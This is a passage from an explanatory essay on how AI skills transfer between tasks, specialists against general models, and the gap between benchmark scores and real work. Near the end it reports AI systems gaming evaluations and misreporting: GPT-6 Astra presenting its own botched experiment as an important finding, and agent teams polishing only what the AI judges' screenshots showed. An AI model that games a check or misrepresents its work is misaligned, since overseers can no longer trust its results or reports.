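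Even so, a model's score can rise substantially without the model learning any new mathematics. Lyu recounts an experiment in which Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for putting an answer in a box, whether or not it was correct. Its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, about half as much as when they rewarded correct answers.

### Games that raise mathematics scores

The most surprising claims of transfer come from games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, a poker game with very few cards, and a simple trading game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the only reward was for winning. The researchers then tested them on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

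| Starting model | Before | After studying expert games | After playing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

After training on poker alone, the first model scored 43.4. Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. They had another AI model label the written reasoning. Late in training, reasoning through separate cases appeared in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. Calculating the average value of a gamble carried over less well, appearing in 78 per cent of games but 28 per cent of solutions, as one would expect if the games and mathematics share only some steps.

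The gains depended heavily on the starting model, however. The three pretrained models gained eight to ten points, while the two that had already been through further training gained two or less. Yin's team had also improved one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Base, by training it on chat. On MATH-500, it gained 4.8 points from games, 7.6 from chat and 8.2 from mathematics. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different methods, but they suggest that games are one of several ways to bring out what this model could nearly do already. But when Liu's team had the model play against an opponent that moved at random, its performance collapsed.

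Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tested the idea with better controls. They used a language model to write 26 new games and had a large model, Qwen3-32B, play these and Liu's three games against itself. Smaller models then studied its reasoning as worked examples. Others studied the same amount of its reasoning about ordinary logic, spatial and mathematics problems. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks:

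| What the model studied | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| Liu's three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| The larger set of games | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 | 53.7 |

The Qwen model improved about as much with examples from ordinary problems as with examples from games, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the larger model's way of reasoning. The games helped slightly more with mathematics, raising that average from 32.5 to 45.7. The ordinary problems raised it to 40.6, even though 43 per cent of them were competition mathematics. The result closest to a failed replication in these studies came from Mistral-Nemo. Liu's three games lowered its mathematics average from 16.1 to 12.3, and playing the games against itself afterwards brought its overall average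 back only to 42.9.

The second row suggests that learning the answer format alone does not help, since those examples also had boxed moves. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of format, because examples without reasoning also teach a model to answer without thinking. Adding more kinds of games helped more than adding more recordings. With the number of recorded games held fixed, training on 23 families of games instead of four raised the Qwen model's average from 59.1 to 63.5, while using more than about 1,000 recordings brought no further gain.

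A third study, *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), compared training on games with training on mathematics and programming. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of characters, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The original model solved 56.0 per cent of 3,100 new reasoning puzzles, compared with 63.5 per cent after training on games, 62.3 per cent after mathematics and 59.0 per cent after programming. Games led mathematics by only 1.2 points, and the margin of error, from 0.4 to 2.0 points, allows for the choice of puzzles but not for luck in a single training run. Some of the puzzles were also games. The researchers could not tell whether the training had helped with competition mathematics or real software repairs.

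The best evidence that puzzles can help with really hard mathematics comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They took OLMo3-7B, which had already learned to follow instructions but had not had reinforcement learning, and trained it further only on four kinds of logic puzzle. They then gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard competition problems and counted those it solved at least once:

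| Stage of training | Problems solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After worked examples of puzzles | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual solutions | 36% |

The last two rows are alternatives that both started from the second row. With 100 problems, any single step of six or seven points could be luck, but the full gain of 20 points is harder to attribute to luck. Because the model had 32 attempts, the gain can't come only from getting a familiar solution right more consistently.

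The model's written solutions changed in ways that fit its scores. After the worked puzzles, it began to check its results and try out guesses in mathematics too, which it had rarely done before. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer runs of calculating and checking, but the model guessed 70 per cent less often and abandoned failed approaches 80 per cent less often. It had become better at carrying out its first idea but worse at looking for alternatives. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of the lost behaviour. So even when transfer succeeded, the model lost some of its problem-solving habits, and a rising score would have hidden that loss.

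### Small models that researchers can check

Nobody knows everything a large model was trained on, but a researcher who trains a small model from scratch can choose every example. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small network of the type behind ChatGPT on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The network's only training data was a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, each written as a line of symbols that gave the starting board and then the moves.

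The network solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

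A random board has about one chance in three million of being within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. Every training solution passed through nearly solved boards, but only the starting board was written out in full, so the network almost certainly never had to read an easy one. Its success on hard boards therefore doesn't show that it can solve easy ones, even within the same puzzle. People would assume that it does, because they learn easy cases first.

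Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, asked how much of a simple task a network learns when it trains only on a harder task that builds on the simple one. In the simple task, four weights lie in five slots on a board, and the network has to add up the weights in each slot. In the harder task, it has to predict what kind of board will come next, which depends only on the total in the first slot and on what earlier boards had in that slot.

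Tsiokos trained networks on prediction alone and found that they learned the parts of the simple task that the harder one rewarded. The test used a *probe*, a simple program that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal numbers. After training, the probe could read the first slot's total on 97 to 98 per cent of boards, up from about a third. For the other four slots, its success rate fell from about 30 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. A more powerful probe could read those totals on about 38 per cent of boards, so the information was still there but harder to extract. When Tsiokos changed the harder task to require all five totals, the simpler probe could read all five on 88 to 95 per cent of boards.

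Even the useful part was imperfect, since three later networks misread 473 boards between them despite very low average error. Of those boards, 433 were at or next to a boundary between two categories. Some networks produced the totals fairly accurately but did not fully use them in their predictions, and connecting the two parts reduced the number of misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. These networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos says that large models still need to be tested for the same behaviour.

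### Forgetting and competition for room

The same experiments show how quickly a network can lose a skill. Tsiokos trained networks that added up every board correctly on prediction alone. After a single update, three runs got 13, 2 and 11 boards right out of a sample of 128. When the training rewarded both tasks, the networks still added up at least 24,419 of the 24,435 possible boards correctly at the end. The networks could therefore do both tasks, and they lost the ability to add because nothing in the new training rewarded keeping it. In a later experiment, updates a tenth of the size did much less damage at first, which fits Huan's finding that models forget less when training changes them less.

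Yin and colleagues found little competition between skills when they mixed their training data. Replacing half of the mathematics problems with chat requests, while keeping the same grading network, left the MATH-500 score almost unchanged (78.6 compared with 78.8) and raised AlpacaEval from 34.3 to 54.0. They found a small trade-off in the choice of reward. Checking the answers to the mathematics half, instead of having the network grade them, raised MATH-500 to 81.0 but lowered AlpacaEval to 46.5. Each run took about three hours, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a model is close to the limit of what it can hold.

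### What a pretrained model brings to a game

Bhatia's network and Liu's Qwen model both became better at a game by practising it, but only the Qwen model could also get better at mathematics. That model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could already solve 73 per cent of MATH-500 before it played any poker. It processes games and equations in the same written language and with the same parameters, so a habit such as checking each case can spread from one to the other. Maniparambil and colleagues chose their starting model because it had already learned some mathematics. They attribute its progress to better searching and checking, since the puzzles contained no mathematical facts to learn.

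Bhatia's network has a vocabulary of 17 symbols, which represent tiles, an empty square and a full stop. It can't take an algebra question as input, just as AlphaZero's chess network couldn't take a shogi board. Even if it learned a general habit of searching from its million puzzles, it has no other knowledge to apply that habit to. Similarly, an untrained network of the same design as Qwen could play poker against itself indefinitely without learning what an equation is.

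## Specialised systems against general models on the same task

Qwen's earlier training gave it a head start when it learned something new. But a specialist's makers can put all their effort into one task, and Goldfeder and colleagues predict that this matters more than such a head start. They think it highly unlikely that an AI asked both to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task. They make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of its network.

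Nobody seems to have built a system for both jobs, so the evidence has to come from other tasks. Any comparison should also account for what each system had available, because the prediction is about the best use of limited resources. A general model with a hundred times a specialist's computing power might win even if the prediction is right.

### Medicine and finance

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial. Xianzhi Li and colleagues soon compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model. On questions that required several steps of calculation from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43 per cent.

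A general model outperformed specialised ones in medicine too, a field for which Goldfeder and colleagues specifically recommend specialists. Google had made Med-PaLM 2 by giving one of its general models further training on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 no further training and changed only how they asked the questions. They showed it similar questions with reasoning it had written itself, asked each new question several times with the answer options reordered, and took the most common answer. GPT-4 beat the previous best results on all nine medical datasets. On a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam, it made 27 per cent fewer errors than the best specialist.

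These results don't show that specialised training was useless. OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, but it was probably far more than Bloomberg used, and GPT-4 might have done better still with medical training. A fairer test would compare a general model with a specialised version of the same model.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares specialised and general models. OpenAI built the specialist, o1-ioi, from o1, a general reasoning model, to compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It gave the model more reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a way of choosing which answers to submit. The model wrote thousands of solutions, a program grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and the system submitted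 the most promising ones from the best groups.

These are the ratings on CodeForces, a website that runs programming contests:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also discarding solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection method | 2214 |
| o3, a more general successor (early version) | 2724 |

The specialised model scored 541 points higher than o1, but only 134 of these came from the extra training. The rest came from the selection method. OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher than the specialised model without any such method.

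The result was similar on the 2024 IOI problems. The specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600, about average for the contestants. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It wrote about 1,000 solutions to each problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check its faster solution, which replaced some of what the engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

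But o3 had also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems had seen newer training data, so the comparison doesn't show that generality made o3 better. Still, a specialist's lead can be brief, since o1-ioi was well ahead of the general model it came from but well behind the next general model.

Specialists have since returned to the top of the same contest. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained specialised versions of two general models from the chip company Nvidia. The models studied solutions that another general model had written to problems from a collection of 22,000. The table gives the percentage each model scored with a single attempt at three sets of contest problems:

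| Model | Type | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (university teams) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General, small | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | Specialist made from it | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General, large | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | Specialist made from it | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | General, from another developer | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

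The small specialist did about as well as a general model 18 times its size, so specialising can greatly reduce the computing power needed. The large model gained much less from specialising, presumably because it was already good at programming. Neither specialist matched GLM-5.2, a general model. When Ficek and colleagues retrained the large specialist on GLM-5.2's solutions, its IOI score rose to 59.4, still below GLM-5.2's score.

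This retrained specialist attempted the 2026 IOI problems during the contest and scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. It worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 solutions, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the results to write the next batch. In the last round it wrote 1,000. The total for the six problems was up to 10,800 solutions, which at the model's usual length would be roughly 900 million tokens (words and parts of words).

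Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 of Nvidia's processors for this. They also compressed the model, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent but let it write 3.7 times as fast. It is hard to say how much of the victory came from specialised training, because Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already reached the gold medal standard on the 2025 problems with a general model by generating and sorting solutions on a large scale.

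### Mathematics

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and one that did only geometry, together solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six, working from the ordinary wording and within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI described its system as a general reasoning model. Google DeepMind's was partly specialised: it was a version of Gemini with extra training in proofs and access to a collection of good solutions.

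AI systems then moved on to open problems. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. At one point, 10,000 sub-agents were working on different parts and variations of the problem. They ran on an unreleased model, so outsiders could not test it on other tasks.

GPT-6 Astra's generality is easier to judge because OpenAI has released the model. According to OpenAI, it scored 98 per cent on the hardest section of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. It also set records in web browsing and operating a computer. It is still better at some things than others. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives it a record 170 for mathematics on a version of the Epoch Capabilities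 Index, but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

### Chess

Chess specialists remain far ahead. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* notes that the rating of Stockfish, the leading chess program, has passed 3700. The table shows some language models' ratings in November 2026, from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*:

| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games | Cost per game |
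|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | $0.04 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | $0.15 |

Under the usual rating formula, a player who is *d* points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

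*1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))*

per game, counting a draw as half a point. With a gap of 1,000 points this comes to 0.003, or about three points in 1,000 games. The real gap is hard to measure because Stockfish's rating comes from a different scale. Ratings of language models also vary with the test. OpenAI's o3 has 1334 on chessbenchllm's list, while *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave it about 758 at its lowest effort setting and Chessdom (2025) reported an estimate of 1686. None of this uncertainty is large enough to put the best language models anywhere near Stockfish.

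The last two rows illustrate how little chess can reveal about a language model's other abilities. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at almost everything else, but on this list it is more than 1,600 points behind GPT-3.5 and below a program that moves at random. One reason may be that about 13 per cent of GPT-4's first attempts at a move were illegal.

Chess programs don't need much computing power to stay ahead. An Anthropic researcher ran a modern chess program on a computer from 1995, and the program beat an older one running on a modern PC, according to *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena* on the Polish site GRYOnline.pl.

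### Protein structure

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is DeepMind's AlphaFold. In the 2020 competition that made it famous, AlphaFold beat other specialised programs, but it wasn't tested against a general model with similar resources, so its success is weaker evidence for their prediction than it looks.

Still, nobody would currently ask a chatbot to work out a protein's shape unaided. The input resembles text, with one letter for each amino acid, but the output is a position in space for every atom. AlphaFold learned to predict these positions from about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories. Researchers at Meta later trained a language model on protein sequences instead of English and used it to predict structures. This specialised model used a general method and worked fairly well, though it was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 while being much faster.

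### Hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, it is less obvious which side is the specialist. Hurricane expert Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. The figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, 2026. AI models also beat the official track forecasts at nearly every range in the 2025 Atlantic season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

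Google DeepMind's weather model is a specialist compared with GPT-6 Astra because it only forecasts weather, but it is more general than the forecasting systems it competes with. *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that forecasters used to need two kinds of model. Coarse global models worked best for a storm's track, which depends on large air currents, and detailed local models for its strength, which depends on processes near its centre. The new model predicts both, along with the weather everywhere else. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its forecasts were on average as good as those other leading models made a day later.

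This is only a partial success for generality within a single field, because skill at forecasting a storm's track did not guarantee skill at forecasting its strength. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of strength in 2026. The best strength forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known errors. Another AI model, from the European weather centre, forecast tracks well in 2025 but forecast strength less accurately than simple historical averages would have.

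The comparison is also a little unfair to human forecasters, who deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady because officials have to decide on evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's predicted track had the smaller average error but jumped about, while the official one shifted steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

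### What separates the two groups

The simplest explanation, that general models win when the data are text, fits medicine, finance and mathematics but fails for chess. It also explains why nobody uses a chatbot to simulate the atmosphere. But language models are furthest behind in chess, even though people have written down millions of games in a notation that any language model can read.

Whether a task draws on broad knowledge is a better guide to which kind of system will do well. A medical question may involve chemistry, statistics and how patients describe pain, and a mathematician may need an idea from a distant field. General training supplies much of this knowledge. In chess, everything that matters is on the board, so knowing history or French doesn't help.

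The computing time per attempt matters most when a task rewards many quick calculations. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that chess programs evaluate millions of positions a second, while language models rely on recognising patterns. DeepMind's weather model makes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, so the 1,000 forecasts it now produces for each storm take less than 17 hours of one chip's time. But the programming contests show that developers will run a much larger model thousands of times when the reward is large enough.

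In medicine and finance, the general model probably had much more computing power than the specialised one, which helps to explain the results. Computing power can't explain the results in chess, where language models lose to opponents that use far less of it.

Of the specialists that lost, BloombergGPT, Med-PaLM 2 and o1-ioi were language models built in much the same way as the general models that beat them, and AlphaProof was partly a language model. The chess programs, AlphaFold and the weather model work differently, and their builders designed them around a board, a molecule or the atmosphere. So a bigger or newer language model seems likely to overtake a specialised language model, but much less likely to overtake a system built on other principles. This conclusion rests on fewer than ten cases, though, and most of them are well known because one system beat another.

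Goldfeder and colleagues agree that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on engineers' knowledge of a field. But they argue that a system still benefits from concentrating on one field, however little its builders know about it. The comparisons between specialists and the models they were built from support this, since o1-ioi beat o1 and both Nvidia specialists beat their original models. However, all three specialists also had extra training, and nobody has yet tested whether the same amount of extra general training would have improved the original models as much.

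### Specialists inside general systems

Many current systems are partly specialised and partly general. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a small general language model to a network from the chess program Leela, adding connections that let the language model use the chess network's internal numbers as it writes. They first trained these connections with simple questions, such as which pieces stand on a given line of squares. The combined system, called Queen, then analysed the positions after its most promising moves, wrote an explanation that drew on those analyses, and trained on the result. After seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, about the level of a typical grandmaster. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071.

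Nearly all of Queen's skill at chess comes from its chess network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives ratings of 2987 for the network alone and 514 for the language model alone. These ratings are rough, because Queen's comes from only 32 games against other programs and the language model alone lost every game it played. Still, the whole system was evidently weaker than its chess network, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. Unlike the network, Queen can explain its moves, though not always well. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored Queen's chess ideas 2.76 out of 5 for coherence and scored its own ideas 3.61.

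A general model can also perform well at a specialised task by running a separate program. An assistant that can use Stockfish will play superb chess, and one that can run AlphaFold will predict protein structures well. This is useful to the person asking, who doesn't care which component did the work. But a win at chess would then be evidence only that the assistant can use Stockfish correctly and at the right time.

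Models that route inputs to different parts of their network are harder to classify. Nemotron-3-Ultra, for example, has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues count such designs as internal specialisation, but the parts need not correspond to subjects. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral found that one of these models routed texts on biology and philosophy to much the same parts, and that grammar seemed to affect the routing more than topic did. If Goldfeder's exception covers every model of this kind, which now includes many of the largest, then no win by one could count against the prediction. The prediction would be easier to test if the exception covered only systems with a part that has been shown to handle one task and little else.

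General models have also begun to build specialists. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each language model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, which it can test in practice games and improve. The finished programs then play one another and nine competitive programs that people wrote. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the best ones, with almost equal scores. The programs are as narrow as Deep Blue, and the language models take no part in the matches, so the scores are evidence of how well the models can program and learn from practice games.

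## From test scores to performance in real work

A language model that can write a good StarCraft program in an hour can presumably write other software too, and employers mostly want to know how far such inferences hold. They need a report, a floor plan or a tax return that they can use without redoing it. Several groups have tested AI on this kind of work, and models often do much worse on it than their benchmark scores would suggest.

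### Consultants with and without GPT-4

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some of the consultants were given GPT-4 and the others worked without AI. About half of the consultants did 18 short tasks for launching a new shoe, such as suggesting ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders scored about 40 per cent higher.

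The other half had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI gave the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who used it.

The researchers chose this second task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a consultant's work would have had the same result. It does show that trained professionals could not reliably tell when to overrule the model. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well find the right brand.

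### How long a task a model can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, compares models with the time that people need. It has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is how long a task takes a person, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, which METR calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

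Suppose *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1. The model would then succeed at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. A horizon of one working day therefore doesn't mean a model can do a day's work unsupervised.

The time horizon of the best models has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a 2025 comparison, METR found horizons of roughly one to three hours for software, mathematics and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons for both kinds of work were growing at similar rates.

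METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses them to assess how well models can do AI research. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

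Even within software, multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take about two. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

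Forecasters also depend heavily on this one set of tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collects 71 quantitative findings from the public record on AI progress, 52 of which come from a single version of METR's time-horizon tests. If something about METR's tasks suits the models, most of that evidence has the same flaw.

Inside AI companies, models seem to manage much shorter tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI's and Google's own research work with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam set out to criticise the forecasts, and the companies may have chosen and timed their tasks quite differently from METR.

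Some of the gap could also come from a smaller *β*. Real projects can be hard for many reasons besides their length, such as missing information or a client who changes her mind. Success then depends less on length, so *β* is smaller, and the 80 per cent horizon shrinks even if the 50 per cent horizon stays the same. A model's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon when *β* is 1, and a sixteenth when *β* is 0.5.

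### Freelance and office work

For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person hardly affects whether a model can do it. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, architectural plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. Human judges compare a model's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success did not fall as the time a professional had needed rose, so a time horizon would be meaningless here. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do fairly quickly.

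The best system at the benchmark's launch produced acceptable work for six projects (2.5 per cent). Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, later managed 38 (15.8 per cent). Some of this increase may be due to the software around the models, which the testers had also improved. They gave Fable 5 up to 24 hours and $150 for each project, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

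A model's work can look finished when it isn't. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model the client had asked for was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the design file to notice this. An AI agent used as a judge, and adjusted to agree with human judges about earlier models, ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent.

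Tests of office work give similar results. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best, but it met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

GDPval is a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, tested five models on GDPval's public tasks and on an extended set of its own. All five scored 13 to 27 percentage points lower on Mercor's tasks. Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public tasks and highest on Mercor's. This would fit with the other four models having learned more from the public tasks, or from similar ones, during training. But Mercor's tasks may just be harder in ways that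 suit Fable 5, and Mercor benefits when public benchmarks look unreliable.

| Test | What the score measures | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Quality on professional tasks | 78.6% |
| GDPval, Mercor's extended set | The same | 65.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks that meet every criterion | 3% |

These results are all for one model, so differences in training can't explain them. Much of the drop comes from counting whole tasks instead of individual criteria. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent is the better measure of how much the model can do, but the 12 per cent is closer to how often its work needs no correction.

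Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's ordinary work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

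The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when it was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

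In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met its standard for employees. But Epoch AI had already removed one task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt and staff had begun to leave it to AI. If the group keeps removing tasks once models master them, the test will always make AI look further from doing the whole job than it is.

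### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton business school, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a wide range of projects before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he judges that the model is "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer.

Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he knew of no published instructions. It read the code that controls the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked the first time. He also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year for at most 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which water and park projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201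 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan, but he stopped before the business had any customers, so the test doesn't show whether the model could run it.

Most of the weaknesses he found were lapses in taste. When he asked for a website recreating W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course, the first version was accurate but very dull. The second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model could fix each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

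The model had more trouble with a project that lasted weeks. According to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article about Mollick's tests, the model directed teams of agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The quality varied, and three teams had separately made a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They decided that a new version had to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges, based on 12 screenshots. Some teams then improved only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules.

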